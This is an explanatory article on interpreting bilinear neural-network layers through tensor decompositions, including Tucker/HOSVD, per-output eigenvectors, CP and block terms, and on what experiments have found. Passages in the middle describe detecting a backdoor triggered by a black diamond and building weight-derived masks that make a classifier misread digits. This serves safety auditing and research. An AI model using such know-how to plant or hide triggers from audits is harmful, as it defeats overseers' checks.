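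Covariance still doesn't show which coordinates are nonzero together. Suppose z_b is √2 or −√2 with equal probability on half of all inputs and zero on the rest, and z_c follows the same distribution with the halves swapped. Both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is zero, so Σ is the identity and the correction changes nothing. But z_b z_c is zero on every input, whereas its mean square would be 1 for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. To detect this, the analyst has to measure the average of z_b²z_c² directly.

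### Comparing layers without data

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the Gaussian assumption to compare whole networks. For two bilinear layers with interaction matrices Qₒ and Rₒ, their measure starts from the sum over outputs of

2⟨Qₒ, Rₒ⟩ + (tr Qₒ)(tr Rₒ)

where ⟨Qₒ, Rₒ⟩ is the inner product of the two matrices. This sum is the average dot product of the two layers' output vectors when both receive the same standard Gaussian inputs. Dividing by the root-mean-square length of each layer's output gives a score between −1 and 1, called tensor similarity. Because the formula uses symmetrised tensors, exchanging W and V or reordering the hidden units doesn't affect it.

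A score of exactly 1 guarantees that the two layers compute the same function, up to a positive factor, even on inputs that are nothing like Gaussian noise. This is because their rescaled outputs agree on all Gaussian inputs except possibly a set of probability zero, and two polynomials that agree so widely are identical. If the score is slightly below 1, the average disagreement over Gaussian inputs is small, but the layers can still differ greatly on some inputs.

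The team tested the measure on a single-layer network trained in stages to recognise house numbers. The network first saw only the digits 0 to 4, then one more digit at each stage until it had all ten. The team then removed the 9s and later brought them back. The interaction matrices for 9 were similar across all checkpoints from stages without 9s, including the stage after their removal, but had almost no similarity to the matrices from stages with 9s. The pattern was much weaker when the team compared the network's outputs instead.

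In a second experiment, a single bilinear layer learned to add numbers modulo 113. Its accuracy on new examples jumped from chance to perfect partway through training, but tensor similarity showed that the function it computed kept changing well after the jump. The measure also extends to deeper networks through a recursion over layers, and the team used it to follow the training of a two-layer language model.

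They also checked how much the score depends on Gaussian inputs. They trained small bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers drawn from one of nine distributions, including a sparse one and a correlated one. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between tensor similarity and output similarity was above 0.9 for eight distributions. This is encouraging, but with only four inputs, few interactions could go unused on the data. Most of the networks also learned the task badly. A bilinear layer without biases can't distinguish x from −x, so accuracy levelled off at about 50% or lower on the six distributions symmetric about zero.

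The correlation fell to 0.61 in one exception, a distribution in which the fourth number was always −10. The fourth number was almost never the second-largest, so the networks learned never to choose it, and many of their weights stopped affecting the answer. The "utions" connection suggests that trained language models have many such weights too.

### Mechanisms that ordinary data never trigger

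The backdoor experiment described earlier is evidence against always weighting a core by data, even though these results might suggest doing so. Tensor similarity detected the backdoor, while comparing outputs on clean images barely did. Comparing outputs on images stamped with the black diamond separated the clean and backdoored checkpoints far better (0.62, against 0.09 on clean images), but only someone who already knows the trigger can run this test.

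Weighting the tensor by the covariance of clean images would probably hide the backdoor again, because clean images rarely vary in the shape of a small diamond. Standard Gaussian inputs are a poor model of photographs, but they vary equally in every direction, including the diamond's, which makes them useful for detecting a backdoor that photographs never trigger.

Pearce and colleagues give another example, in a classifier of handwritten digits trained without regularisation. Its eigenvectors showed overfitting at the outer edge of the image, on pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of samples. They used these patterns to build a mask that covers only those pixels and makes the network misread digits. This took only the weights, without any further training or running the network. Weighting by ordinary images would have ranked these interactions near the bottom.

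So whether an analyst can ignore such weights depends on the purpose. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter much less for alignment than the connections a model needs, but they aren't fully convinced. They also mention the hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail.

A backdoor can look the same as a meaningless connection, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", in this kind of analysis, because both can have large weights and almost no effect on ordinary data. The weights determine what output a pair of coordinates would produce if both were active, but not whether anyone will ever supply an input that activates both. It's therefore best to report the size of an entry and its measured effect separately. An analyst explaining ordinary behaviour can start with the largest effects, while entries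 with large weights and no measured effect are worth examining in a safety audit.

### Normalisation

Most transformers rescale the input before each MLP layer, which affects what the core describes. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector x by r, the root mean square of its coordinates, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. We can fold the gains into W and V, but not the division by r, because r depends on the input.

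In a bilinear layer without biases, every output is quadratic in x, so dividing x by r divides all the interactions by r². At any one input, this leaves their signs and relative sizes unchanged. With biases, the layer also has linear terms, which are divided by r, and constant terms, which don't change. The relative sizes of the quadratic, linear and constant terms therefore vary with r from input to input.

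Interactions are harder to compare between inputs. If an input consists of two features at right angles, each of strength 1, its squared length is 2. Adding a third feature of strength 2 at right angles to both raises the squared length to 6 and reduces the interaction between the first two to a third of its previous value, even though no core entry connects the third feature to this pair. The core describes the layer as a function of the normalised input, and the layer's second derivatives are constant only with respect to that input.

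Normalisation makes the Gaussian assumption a little more realistic. A normalised vector with 512 coordinates always has a squared length of 512, and a standard Gaussian vector has the same squared length on average. This is a reason to fold in the gains before computing an HOSVD, since otherwise the tensor's input would be the rescaled vector, whose length varies. However, normalisation fixes only the overall length, so directions can still have very different variances.

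Much of the evidence in this section comes from models that avoid the problem. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues left normalisation out of their house-number classifier, and in their language model they divide by a single number computed from the first token. The transformer Turner and colleagues studied has no normalisation.

### Cancellation

Large entries can also cancel on every realistic input. Suppose an output is 10z₁z₂ − 10z₁z₃, which corresponds to core entries of 5 and −5, and z₂ and z₃ are nearly equal in practice. If z₁ and z₂ are 1 and z₃ is 0.99, the two terms are 10 and −9.9, and the output is only 0.1. An analyst who looked only at the first entry would report a strong interaction, even though the second term nearly cancels it. Removing either term alone would change the output by about 10, so testing entries one at a time would also make both look important.

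Turner and colleagues found a similar case in a feature that is active on newline characters in computer code. The feature depended on signs of code earlier in the text, and its direct connections to other kinds of whitespace kept it from responding to them. Its largest positive connections, however, came from positions in the text, which suggested that it tracked position. Positions also reached the feature through the attention layer, and when one of these two contributions rose by 1, the other fell by 0.99 on average, so their sum stayed nearly constant.

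The choice of axes can also create cancellation. In one of their language models, Pearce and colleagues studied an output feature that responds to negated sentiment. Its interaction matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature on its own activates both eigenvectors about equally. If both components are 3, the terms are 0.62 × 3² = 5.58 and −0.66 × 3² = −5.94, so the output is only −0.36. With the sparse autoencoder's features as axes, this small effect appears directly as a negligible diagonal entry for the sentiment feature.

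For standard Gaussian inputs, the contributions of different entries to the output's variance add up, because the products they weight are uncorrelated. An entry's share of the tensor's squared size is then also its share of the variance. This does not hold when activations are correlated, so an analyst should measure the effect of a group of entries together rather than add up their separate effects.

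### Small errors in the weights and large errors in the output

The HOSVD bound gives an advance limit on the weight error from truncating a core, but the output error depends on the input. Let E be the difference between an output direction's interaction matrix before and after truncation. For an input x, the output along that direction changes by xᵀEx. The size of this change is at most the squared length of x times the largest absolute eigenvalue of E.

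Pearce and colleagues hope researchers could use the weights left out of an explanation to prove limits on a layer's output. RMSNorm helps because it fixes the input's length. Suppose Q has 512 inputs and ‖Q‖ = 1, and the truncation error E has ‖E‖ = 0.1, so ‖E‖² is 1% of ‖Q‖². If E is spread evenly over all its eigenvectors, the output error is at most 2.3. If E lies along a single eigenvector, the error can reach 51. For comparison, the output's standard deviation for Gaussian inputs is about 1.4. The largest eigenvalue of E therefore indicates the worst case much better than ‖E‖ alone.

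Even with a tight limit on absolute error, the relative error can be large when the correct output is small. Suppose a layer computes y = 10x₁² + 0.1x₂x₃, and truncation keeps only x₁. This removes 0.005% of the sum of squared weights. But when x₁ is 0 and the other two inputs are 1, the correct output is 0.1 and the truncated layer gives 0, so the relative error is 100%. If such inputs are rare, they will barely affect the average error on a test set, although a later layer may depend on the x₂x₃ term.

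Standard tests can miss the same problem. Pearce and colleagues could reduce their digit classifiers to a handful of eigenvectors per digit with about a 0.01% loss of accuracy, but they measured this loss on ordinary test images. In their language models, they compared truncated and actual feature activations only on inputs where the feature was active, and the poor matches were mostly for features with low activations. For the negation feature, truncated and actual activations had a correlation of 0.66 over all active inputs and 0.76 for the largest activations.

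The analyst can also use the weights to construct and inspect the worst-case input without any data. Among inputs of a fixed length, the one with the largest error is the eigenvector of E whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. But the analyst can't tell from this layer's weights whether the rest of the network can ever produce that input.

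## How does Tucker compare with other ways of factoring the same tensor?

In a Tucker decomposition, every output uses the same input directions, but the core has cross terms, which are products of two different latent coordinates. Other ways of factoring the weight tensor remove some or all of the cross terms, but they need more input directions, give each output its own set, or are harder to fit.

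The three-input layer from earlier is small enough to try them all on. Its outputs are y₁ = 3(x₁ + x₂)x₃ and y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)². In the latent coordinates s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and x₃, they become

y₁ = 4.24 s·x₃ and y₂ = 2s²

so Tucker describes the layer with two input directions and one cross term.

### One output at a time

The main method in both papers by Pearce and colleagues is to diagonalise one interaction matrix at a time. The analyst picks an output direction u, such as the unembedding vector of a digit, and computes its interaction matrix Q. Because Q is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length one with real eigenvalues λᵢ, and the output along u is

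xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)²

This sum has no cross terms, so each eigenvector contributes separately, and the sign of its eigenvalue shows whether it raises or lowers the output. Truncation is also simpler than in Tucker. Keeping the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value gives the closest rank-k matrix to Q, so iteration cannot improve it.

In the three-input layer, y₂ is already a square, with the single eigenvector s. For y₁ the eigenvectors are p = (s + x₃)/√2 and q = (s − x₃)/√2, and

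y₁ = 2.12p² − 2.12q²

The two outputs now use three directions, p, q and s, which all lie in one plane. Both outputs depend on s, but their lists of eigenvectors have no direction in common. The interaction between s and x₃ is also harder to recognise, because it has become a difference of two squares. The same happens to any product of two perpendicular features, so eigenvectors are better for finding what drives an output than for finding which pairs of features interact.

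When Pearce and colleagues built masks to make a digit classifier fail, they had to correct for overlap between the digits' eigenvector bases, because an input along one digit's eigenvector can also activate those of other digits. They took the pseudo-inverse of a matrix of ten leading eigenvectors, which gives for each eigenvector a direction that activates it and none of the other nine. The corrected mask did not resemble a 3, although the eigenvector it was built from did.

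The eigenvectors for a single output are always perpendicular, which can split a feature between several of them. They can also combine unrelated features. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues imagine a dataset in which each digit occupies only one quadrant of the image, and they expect that a single eigenvector would contain a feature for each quadrant. Equal eigenvalues would be enough to cause this, because any rotation of the four quadrant features would then be an equally valid set of eigenvectors.

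### When can all outputs share one diagonal basis?

It would be convenient to have one set of perpendicular input directions in which every output is a sum of squares. Suppose the columns of C are such directions. The interaction matrix of each output o is then Qₒ = CDₒCᵀ, where Dₒ is diagonal. Since CᵀC is the identity, multiplying the matrices of two outputs gives

QₒQₚ = CDₒDₚCᵀ = CDₚDₒCᵀ = QₚQₒ

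because the order of two diagonal matrices doesn't affect their product. So the interaction matrices must commute. A standard theorem gives the converse, that symmetric matrices which all commute with one another have a common set of perpendicular eigenvectors.

The slices of the three-input layer fail this test. In the coordinates s and x₃, the slice for y₁ has rows (0, 2.12) and (2.12, 0), and the slice for y₂ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). The y₁ slice times the y₂ slice has 4.24 in the bottom left corner, while the product in the reverse order has it in the top right. So no rotation of s and x₃ can remove the cross terms from both outputs.

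We also have no reason to expect a trained layer to pass the test. A layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units has about 3.1 million weights. If all its interaction matrices commuted, about 393,000 numbers would determine them, namely 130,816 angles for the shared basis and 512 eigenvalues for each output. Commuting would severely restrict such a layer, so its Tucker core will generally have off-diagonal entries whichever perpendicular directions we choose.

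Dooms and colleagues make the same trade-off in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. Their algorithm finds one orthogonal basis for each layer's inputs but leaves off-diagonal entries in the interaction matrices. They interpret these entries as gates that multiply different inputs together.

### Factoring only the output mode

Diagonalising one output at a time requires output directions. When none are available, Pearce and colleagues compute them from the tensor, using a procedure that they call HOSVD:

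1. Flatten each output's interaction matrix into a row, which gives the output unfolding.
2. Take its SVD. Each left singular vector uᵢ is an output direction. Fold each right singular vector back into a square matrix Qᵢ, so that the output along uᵢ is σᵢxᵀQᵢx, where σᵢ is the singular value.
3. Diagonalise each Qᵢ as before, which is possible because every Qᵢ is symmetric.

In standard terminology, the first two steps are a Tucker-1 decomposition, which Tarasov and colleagues define as a Tucker decomposition that compresses only one mode. They note that it reduces to a truncated SVD. The output directions are the same as the columns of A in a full HOSVD, but the procedure computes no input factor matrix C, so there are no shared latent coordinates and no small core. With 100 output directions and 512 inputs, the matrices Qᵢ have 26 million entries, whereas a Tucker core with 100 input directions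 has one million. The third step replaces these 26 million entries with up to 51,200 eigenvectors, which overlap from one output direction to the next.

For the three-input layer, the SVD returns y₁ and y₂ as the output directions, and the third step returns p, q and s again. The result doesn't show that two input directions would have been enough.

Compressing only one mode gives the smallest possible error for the number of output directions kept, because a truncated SVD is the best approximation of a matrix and the other modes are not truncated. Truncating all three modes with HOSVD does not guarantee the smallest error. Ranking the output directions by singular value also shows which have the largest weights, which is useful when there are too many outputs to examine separately. Pearce and colleagues expect the procedure to become more useful, but also to require more computation, as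 the number of output classes grows.

The opposite choice is a Tucker-2 decomposition, which compresses two modes. For a bilinear layer, these can be the two input modes, with a shared C, while the output mode is left uncompressed. For a classifier with ten classes and 20 input directions, the core consists of ten symmetric 20 × 20 matrices with 2,100 distinct entries in total, few enough for a person to look through.

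### The hidden units are already a CP decomposition

The canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of terms, each the product of one vector per mode. It is a Tucker decomposition whose core is zero except where all three indices are equal. A bilinear layer already has this form, because its raw tensor, before symmetrisation, has the entries

Σₕ P(o, h) W(h, i) V(h, j)

Each hidden unit h is one term in the factorization. Its vectors are column h of P, row h of W and row h of V, so no fitting is necessary.

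CP appeals to analysts because it can be unique up to the order of the terms and the scale of their vectors. Tarasov and colleagues give the best-known condition for this, due to Joseph Kruskal. It uses the k-rank of a set of vectors, which is the largest number k such that every choice of k vectors from the set is linearly independent. For a three-way tensor with R terms, the decomposition is unique if the k-ranks of the three sets satisfy

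k_P + k_W + k_V ≥ 2R + 2

A set of vectors with d coordinates has a k-rank of at most d. If the layer has d inputs and d outputs, the three k-ranks therefore add up to at most 3d, and the condition can hold only if R is at most 1.5d − 1. For d = 512, the limit is 767 hidden units, but the six-layer TinyStories model of Pearce and colleagues has 2,048 in each layer. One of their digit classifiers, with 300 inputs, 300 hidden units and ten outputs, could narrowly meet the condition, because its k-ranks can add up to 610 and need to reach only 602.

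However, Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a layer that fails it can still have a unique decomposition. Luca Chiantini and Giorgio Ottaviani proved in 2012 that for a 512 × 512 × 512 tensor, a sum of up to about 16,000 terms has only one CP decomposition for almost every choice of the terms. Trained weights aren't random, and two hidden units with parallel weight vectors could break uniqueness, but the layer's size alone is no reason to expect many decompositions.

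The more serious problem is that this uniqueness gives the analyst little new information. If the raw tensor has only one CP decomposition with 2,048 terms, those terms are the layer's hidden units, which the analyst already had. The result would help only if individual hidden units were features. To learn anything new, the analyst has to fit a different number of terms or factor the symmetrised tensor, and the uniqueness guarantee for the original weights doesn't apply in either case.

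### What symmetrisation does to CP

A decomposition that describes the layer's function has to start from the symmetrised tensor B. Symmetrisation turns each hidden unit's single term into two. One way to write them is as squares:

(wₕᵀx)(vₕᵀx) = ¼((wₕ + vₕ)ᵀx)² − ¼((wₕ − vₕ)ᵀx)²

A layer with H hidden units now has 2H terms, and the two squares from each hidden unit have parallel output vectors. Parallel vectors are linearly dependent, so the k-rank of the output vectors is 1. The k-rank of each set of input vectors is at most 2H, the number of terms. The three k-ranks therefore sum to at most 4H + 1. Kruskal's condition requires a sum of at least 4H + 2, so it fails for every layer.

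The condition fails here, and the decomposition is in fact not unique. Doubling wₕ and halving vₕ leaves their product unchanged but changes the two directions on the right-hand side. Tarasov and colleagues recommend CP when the factors should carry meaning, on the grounds that it is the only one of their formats with a uniqueness guarantee. For a bilinear layer, that guarantee applies to a tensor that the layer's function doesn't determine, and we lose it when we write the symmetrised tensor as these squares.

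Symmetrisation can also raise the number of terms that CP needs. The three-input layer has two hidden units, but its symmetrised tensor needs three terms, for example p², q² and s². Two terms can nevertheless come as close as we like. Take a small number ε and use only the directions s and s + εx₃:

(2.12/ε)[(s + εx₃)² − s²] = 4.24 s·x₃ + 2.12 εx₃²

The right-hand side is y₁ plus a small error, and y₂ needs only s². With ε = 0.01, the error in y₁ is about 0.02x₃², but the two squares have weights of 212 and −212, and their directions are less than one degree apart. Making ε smaller always reduces the error, so no best approximation with two terms exists. A fitting program would eventually stop and return two nearly identical directions with large weights of opposite sign, neither of which means anything by itself.

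Tarasov and colleagues report that for two or more terms, the tensors without a best CP approximation can fill a set of positive volume, so a randomly chosen tensor can be one of them. They also note that computing the smallest number of terms for an exact CP decomposition is NP-hard, so in practice the analyst has to guess the number. Constraints such as orthogonality, sparsity or non-negativity are the usual way to stabilise the fit, but each adds an assumption about the features.

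The difference between the formats also affects what a layer can learn. Dooms and colleagues point out that a bilinear layer is less expressive than a layer in which every entry of the tensor is a free parameter, because it has only one term per hidden unit. In *Tucker Decomposition for Interpretable Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Halatsis, Chrysos and colleagues compare networks that compute polynomials with weights in CP or Tucker form. They consider Tucker potentially superior, especially when parameters are scarce, but add that choices unrelated to the decomposition also affect the results. Training a layer directly in Tucker form would give the analyst factors and a core without any decomposition, but the basis would still be arbitrary because training can settle on any mixture of the columns that computes the same function.

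### Blocks of interacting directions

Block-term decomposition lies between CP and Tucker. It writes the tensor as a sum of small Tucker decompositions, each with its own output directions, input directions and core. It reduces to Tucker when there is only one block, and to CP when every block has one direction per mode. Cross terms occur only within blocks. If a layer handled negation in one group of features and punctuation in another, each group could have its own block, and the analyst could study a few small cores instead of one large one.

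The block-term format also fits the symmetrised hidden units better than CP does. Each unit becomes a block with one output direction and two input directions, wₕ and vₕ, which interact only through their product. Doubling wₕ and halving vₕ no longer changes the decomposition. Lieven De Lathauwer, who introduced block terms in 2008, proved that a decomposition into blocks with one output direction each is unique if the input directions of all the blocks together are linearly independent and no two output directions are parallel. A layer with 512 inputs can meet the first requirement only if it has at most 256 hidden units, an eighth of the number in each layer of the six-layer TinyStories model. These conditions, too, are sufficient but not necessary. But if the blocks are the hidden units, a unique decomposition again gives the analyst only the units they already had.

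Larger blocks might correspond to something new, but they are harder to find. The analyst has to choose the number of blocks and the size of each, and Tarasov and colleagues describe the fitting as more involved than for CP or Tucker. Within each block, the directions can still mix as freely as in Tucker. No one seems to have published an attempt to fit larger blocks to a bilinear layer.

### Learning a dictionary from the weights

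Pearce and colleagues suggest another way to avoid perpendicular directions, which is to apply sparse dictionary learning to the weight tensor. Sparse autoencoders already do this for activations. For the weights, one could look for an input dictionary D with more directions than dimensions and write each interaction matrix as

Qₒ ≈ DSₒDᵀ

where most entries of Sₒ are zero. This is a Tucker decomposition with too many input directions and a sparse core. The directions could overlap, as features in superposition do, and sparsity would have to do the work that orthogonality does in HOSVD, which is to choose among the many cores that reproduce the same tensor.

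The shortage of examples would probably be a difficulty. Pearce and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on about 150 million tokens, but a layer with 512 outputs provides only 512 interaction matrices. Although the two counts aren't entirely comparable, because each matrix contains far more numbers than an activation, a dictionary of several thousand directions would still have little to generalise from.

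As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a decomposition of a bilinear layer. The closest work on weights is *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which approximates a single weight matrix by the product of two sparse matrices. Each inner dimension of the product is a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Finding the best sparse factors is NP-hard, so the method alternates between the two matrices, holding one fixed while it fits the other by least squares and then sets all but the largest entries of the fitted matrix to zero.

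By default, Yan and colleagues measure the error on a small sample of activations, so the fit is most accurate for inputs that the model often receives. A second version uses only the weights and treats all input directions as equally important. The default version matches the accuracy of transcoders (sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer) with less than 1% of the training data. At equal accuracy, its circuits need fewer connections, in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. Yan and colleagues also tested exact factorisations into dense matrices and conclude that factoring alone doesn't explain the advantage, so sparsity seems to matter.

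The method would need changes before it suited a bilinear layer. Applying it to W and V separately gives each branch its own units, so multiplying the branches produces a core with different factors for the two input modes. The fit would also minimise the errors in W and V, although only the error in the symmetrised tensor affects the layer's outputs. Finally, the units are sparse in the model's original coordinates, which in a language model rarely mean anything to a person. So although a circuit with few connections is easier to study, its units aren't necessarily features.

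The bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and colleagues are closer in form. In one version, each unit is a weighted sum of a few squared projections onto directions from a dictionary that all units share. An interaction matrix in this form would be Σⱼ cⱼdⱼdⱼᵀ with only a few nonzero weights cⱼ. The matrices would share input directions and have no cross terms, which is possible because the directions needn't be perpendicular and can outnumber the dimensions. But Dooms and colleagues train the autoencoders to reconstruct activations, so the dictionary describes what the model represents, not how one layer computes its outputs.

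### Choosing between them

If the analyst already has a meaningful output direction and wants to know which inputs drive it, diagonalising that direction's interaction matrix is the better choice. It takes little compute, and its truncation is optimal. Tucker is more useful for finding out whether several outputs rely on the same inputs, or which pairs of directions interact, since answering either question requires input directions that the outputs share. CP is worth fitting mainly when there is a separate reason to think the layer consists of a few independent products. The table assumes each method factors the symmetrised tensor.

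| Method | Needs output directions? | Shared input basis? | Cross terms | Uniqueness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker by HOSVD | No | Yes, perpendicular | Generally many | Axes fixed up to sign if singular values are distinct; otherwise only subspaces | Low: one eigenvalue problem for the outputs and one for the inputs |
| Per-output eigendecomposition | Yes | No, one basis per output | None | Up to sign if eigenvalues are distinct | Low: one eigenvalue problem per output |
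| Output-mode SVD (Tucker-1), then eigenvectors | No | No, one basis per output direction | None | Up to sign if singular values and eigenvalues are distinct | Low to moderate: one SVD, then one eigenvalue problem per direction kept |
| CP with squares | No | One list of directions, not perpendicular | None | Not for the squares obtained from hidden units; possible for other sets of terms | High: iterative fit, number of terms unknown, best fit may not exist |
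| Block-term | No | Only within each block | Only within each block | Blocks under extra conditions; directions within a block can mix | High: iterative fit, number and sizes of blocks unknown |
| Dictionary learning on weights | No | Yes, with more directions than dimensions | Few, if the core is sparse | No general guarantee | High: iterative fit, apparently untried on a bilinear layer's tensor |

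## What has been found in trained bilinear layers?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a full Tucker decomposition to a trained bilinear layer and tested whether its core entries behave as interactions between features. In their survey of tensor methods for language models, Tarasov and colleagues find only three substantive works on interpretability. Only one of these, by Pearce and colleagues, factors the weights of trained bilinear layers, using eigenvectors and an output-mode SVD. Of the other two, one adds products of features to a sparse autoencoder's decoder, and the other rewrites a whole transformer as one tensor that changes with the input. *Compression and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Tucker Tensor Layer* (2019) concerns ordinary deep networks, not bilinear layers.

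Nobody has checked whether the pairs of directions with large core entries correspond to things a person can name, and whether they do so more often than pairs from a randomly rotated core. A direct test would have to check this, because every core entry correctly predicts how the layer responds to its pair of directions, even if the directions are random. The experiments below use closely related factorizations and address narrower questions, mostly about one output at a time.

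### How many directions does an output need?

In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. Each network had a linear embedding, a bilinear layer with 300 inputs and 300 hidden units, and a linear map to ten scores, one per digit. They diagonalised each digit's interaction matrix and kept only the ten eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. This reduced accuracy by less than 1%, and the loss shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more eigenvectors.

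So each digit's score depends mainly on a few directions. A small Tucker core also requires the outputs to share their directions. Suppose a layer has 512 inputs and 512 outputs, and each output is the square of the input's component along its own direction, with all the directions at right angles. Every interaction matrix then has rank one, but the layer uses 512 input directions, and no smaller C can reproduce it. In the MNIST network, ten eigenvectors for each of ten digits could span up to 100 of the 300 dimensions, and the accuracy figures don't show how many they span.

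Tarasov and colleagues describe a compression method that stacks a language model's attention weights into a tensor and fits a Tucker decomposition to it. They note that an accurate fit needs a high rank, which makes the core large. This is the closest evidence on how small a Tucker core can be, and it gives some reason for caution about bilinear layers, though attention weights may have a different structure.

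The rank also depends on how the network was trained. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce and colleagues measured it with the ratio

(Σ|λᵢ|)² / Σλᵢ²

which equals k when k eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero. More weight decay lowered this number, while adding Gaussian noise to the training images raised it. (Elsewhere in the paper they write that noise gives a lower-rank spectrum, which conflicts with their own measurement.) Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels also raised the rank, because the network learned the same stroke at several positions. MNIST digits normally sit in the centre of the image, so part of the low rank probably comes from the dataset.

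In the same paper, Pearce and colleagues trained three bilinear transformer language models, a 6-layer one on TinyStories and two with 12 and 16 layers on web text. At a layer about two thirds of the way through each model, they computed an interaction matrix for each output feature of a sparse autoencoder. They then predicted the feature's activation from the matrix's top eigenvectors alone. With one eigenvector, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged about 0.65. With two, it exceeded 0.75 for most features.

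These correlations are high for such a severe truncation, but a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56% of the variance in a feature's activation. The correlations also cover only inputs on which the feature was active, and Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they are generally lower on inputs where it was inactive. The result therefore supports the claim that a few directions determine how strongly an active feature responds, but it is weaker evidence that those directions determine whether the feature is active.

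The result also depends on how long the sparse autoencoder trained. In the comparison of five autoencoders described earlier, the correlation rose with every doubling of training time, while the share of the model's performance they preserved rose only from 0.60 to 0.66. With little training, the features fell into two groups, which two eigenvectors approximated either well or badly. With more training, most features moved into the well-approximated group.

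Low rank must be a property of particular output directions rather than of the whole weight tensor, since the layer's weights were the same throughout. One hopeful explanation is that longer training finds the directions the layer really computes, and these have simple interaction matrices. If so, low rank would be a useful sign of a good output direction. But HOSVD chooses output directions by the size of their slices, not by the slices' rank, so its core slices may be complicated even if the interaction matrices of well-chosen features are simple.

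Low rank also appears in arithmetic tasks. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, trained networks to multiply two numbers modulo 97. For each possible answer, they put the network's scores in a table with rows for the first number and columns for the second. After they subtracted row and column averages, about 25 dimensions accounted for 90% of the squared size of the bilinear network's tables.

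They interpret this as the network finding a low-rank structure in multiplication, but the table of correct answers isn't low-rank. For any nonzero answer, the table has a single 1 in each nonzero row and column. It therefore has 96 equal singular values, and 25 dimensions would capture only about a quarter of its squared Frobenius norm. The network can use fewer dimensions because the correct answer only has to get the highest score. The result is evidence that a bilinear network can learn a compact solution, but not that it recovers the structure of the task.

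### Do the directions have a meaning?

Researchers can view an eigenvector of an image classifier as a picture by mapping it back to pixels through the embedding. In the later MNIST networks of Pearce and colleagues, the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue usually emphasises a stroke typical of its digit or resembles the whole digit. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the top horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. Negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret, but they generally respond to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, the leading eigenvectors respond to local edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

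However, a single eigenvector can be misleading. In one of the 2024 networks, the three images that most strongly activate the first positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. The first negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so the two contributions probably cancel on 4s. An analyst who looked only at the positive eigenvector would think the network confuses the two digits. Some eigenvectors also combine 1s that slant in different directions, one in their positive part and one in their negative part, because the layer squares the projection, which removes its sign.

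How clear the eigenvectors look also depends on training. Without regularisation, the 2024 eigenvectors looked noisy and showed overfitting at the edge of the image, like the unregularised classifier described earlier. Adding noise to the input of every layer removed the edge patterns and raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay removed fine-grained noise but lowered accuracy. Networks trained with both methods were about as accurate as networks trained with neither, but their eigenvectors were much easier to interpret. Results from carefully regularised networks may therefore not carry over to others.

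#### Consistency between training runs

The leading eigenvectors are fairly consistent across runs. In the later paper, the leading eigenvectors for each digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 across networks of the same size (1 means that two directions are identical), and the similarity was higher for larger networks. In the 2024 paper, Pearce and colleagues compared each eigenvector with its best match, whatever the match's rank, and found similarities of about 0.9 for the top five or so eigenvectors per digit. Between networks with 300 and 30 dimensions, the similarity fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, although the matched pictures could still look alike.

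The similarity of eigenvectors across separately trained networks shows that the networks have more in common than their accuracy, but it doesn't show that the eigenvectors are features. An interaction matrix determines its eigenvectors up to sign when the eigenvalues are distinct, and the layer's function determines the matrix. Two networks that learn similar functions will therefore have similar eigenvectors, whether or not those eigenvectors mean anything. The leading principal components of a dataset are also stable from sample to sample, but people don't usually take this as proof that each component is a concept.

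#### The output-mode SVD

In the published experiment closest to a Tucker decomposition, Pearce and colleagues applied the output-mode SVD to an MNIST network. They found that the output direction with the largest singular value separates 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, from 5, which has a prominent horizontal one. The next direction also contrasts horizontal and vertical lines, but mainly in the top half of the image, and separates digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Less important directions respond to parts of digits that are harder to describe. Single digits such as 5 or 6 dominate some directions.

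Pearce and colleagues conclude that, for MNIST, the results are not particularly more interpretable than those from analysing one digit at a time. MNIST leaves little room for improvement, because a network with ten outputs has at most ten output directions to find, and the digits are already a meaningful set. The experiment does show that the weights alone can reveal a contrast that several digits share. It provides no evidence about cross terms between input directions, because the researchers diagonalised the interaction matrix of each output direction afterwards.

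#### Recovering a known rule

In most of these experiments, the only check on an interpretation is whether it looks plausible. But one task mentioned earlier, in which a network compares digits with a hidden target image, has a known answer. It comes from Stephen Casper's 2023 challenge, in which researchers had to work out a classifier's labelling rule. The rule was "true" if an image closely resembled either the target, a picture of a 1, or the target with black and white exchanged, and "false" otherwise.

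Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same rule and diagonalised the difference between its two outputs. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the hidden picture and was enough to perform the task. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit quirks of the training images and disappeared with stronger regularisation. Earlier solutions to the challenge needed the dataset and several kinds of analysis, but they were for the original network, which isn't bilinear and can't be decomposed in this way.

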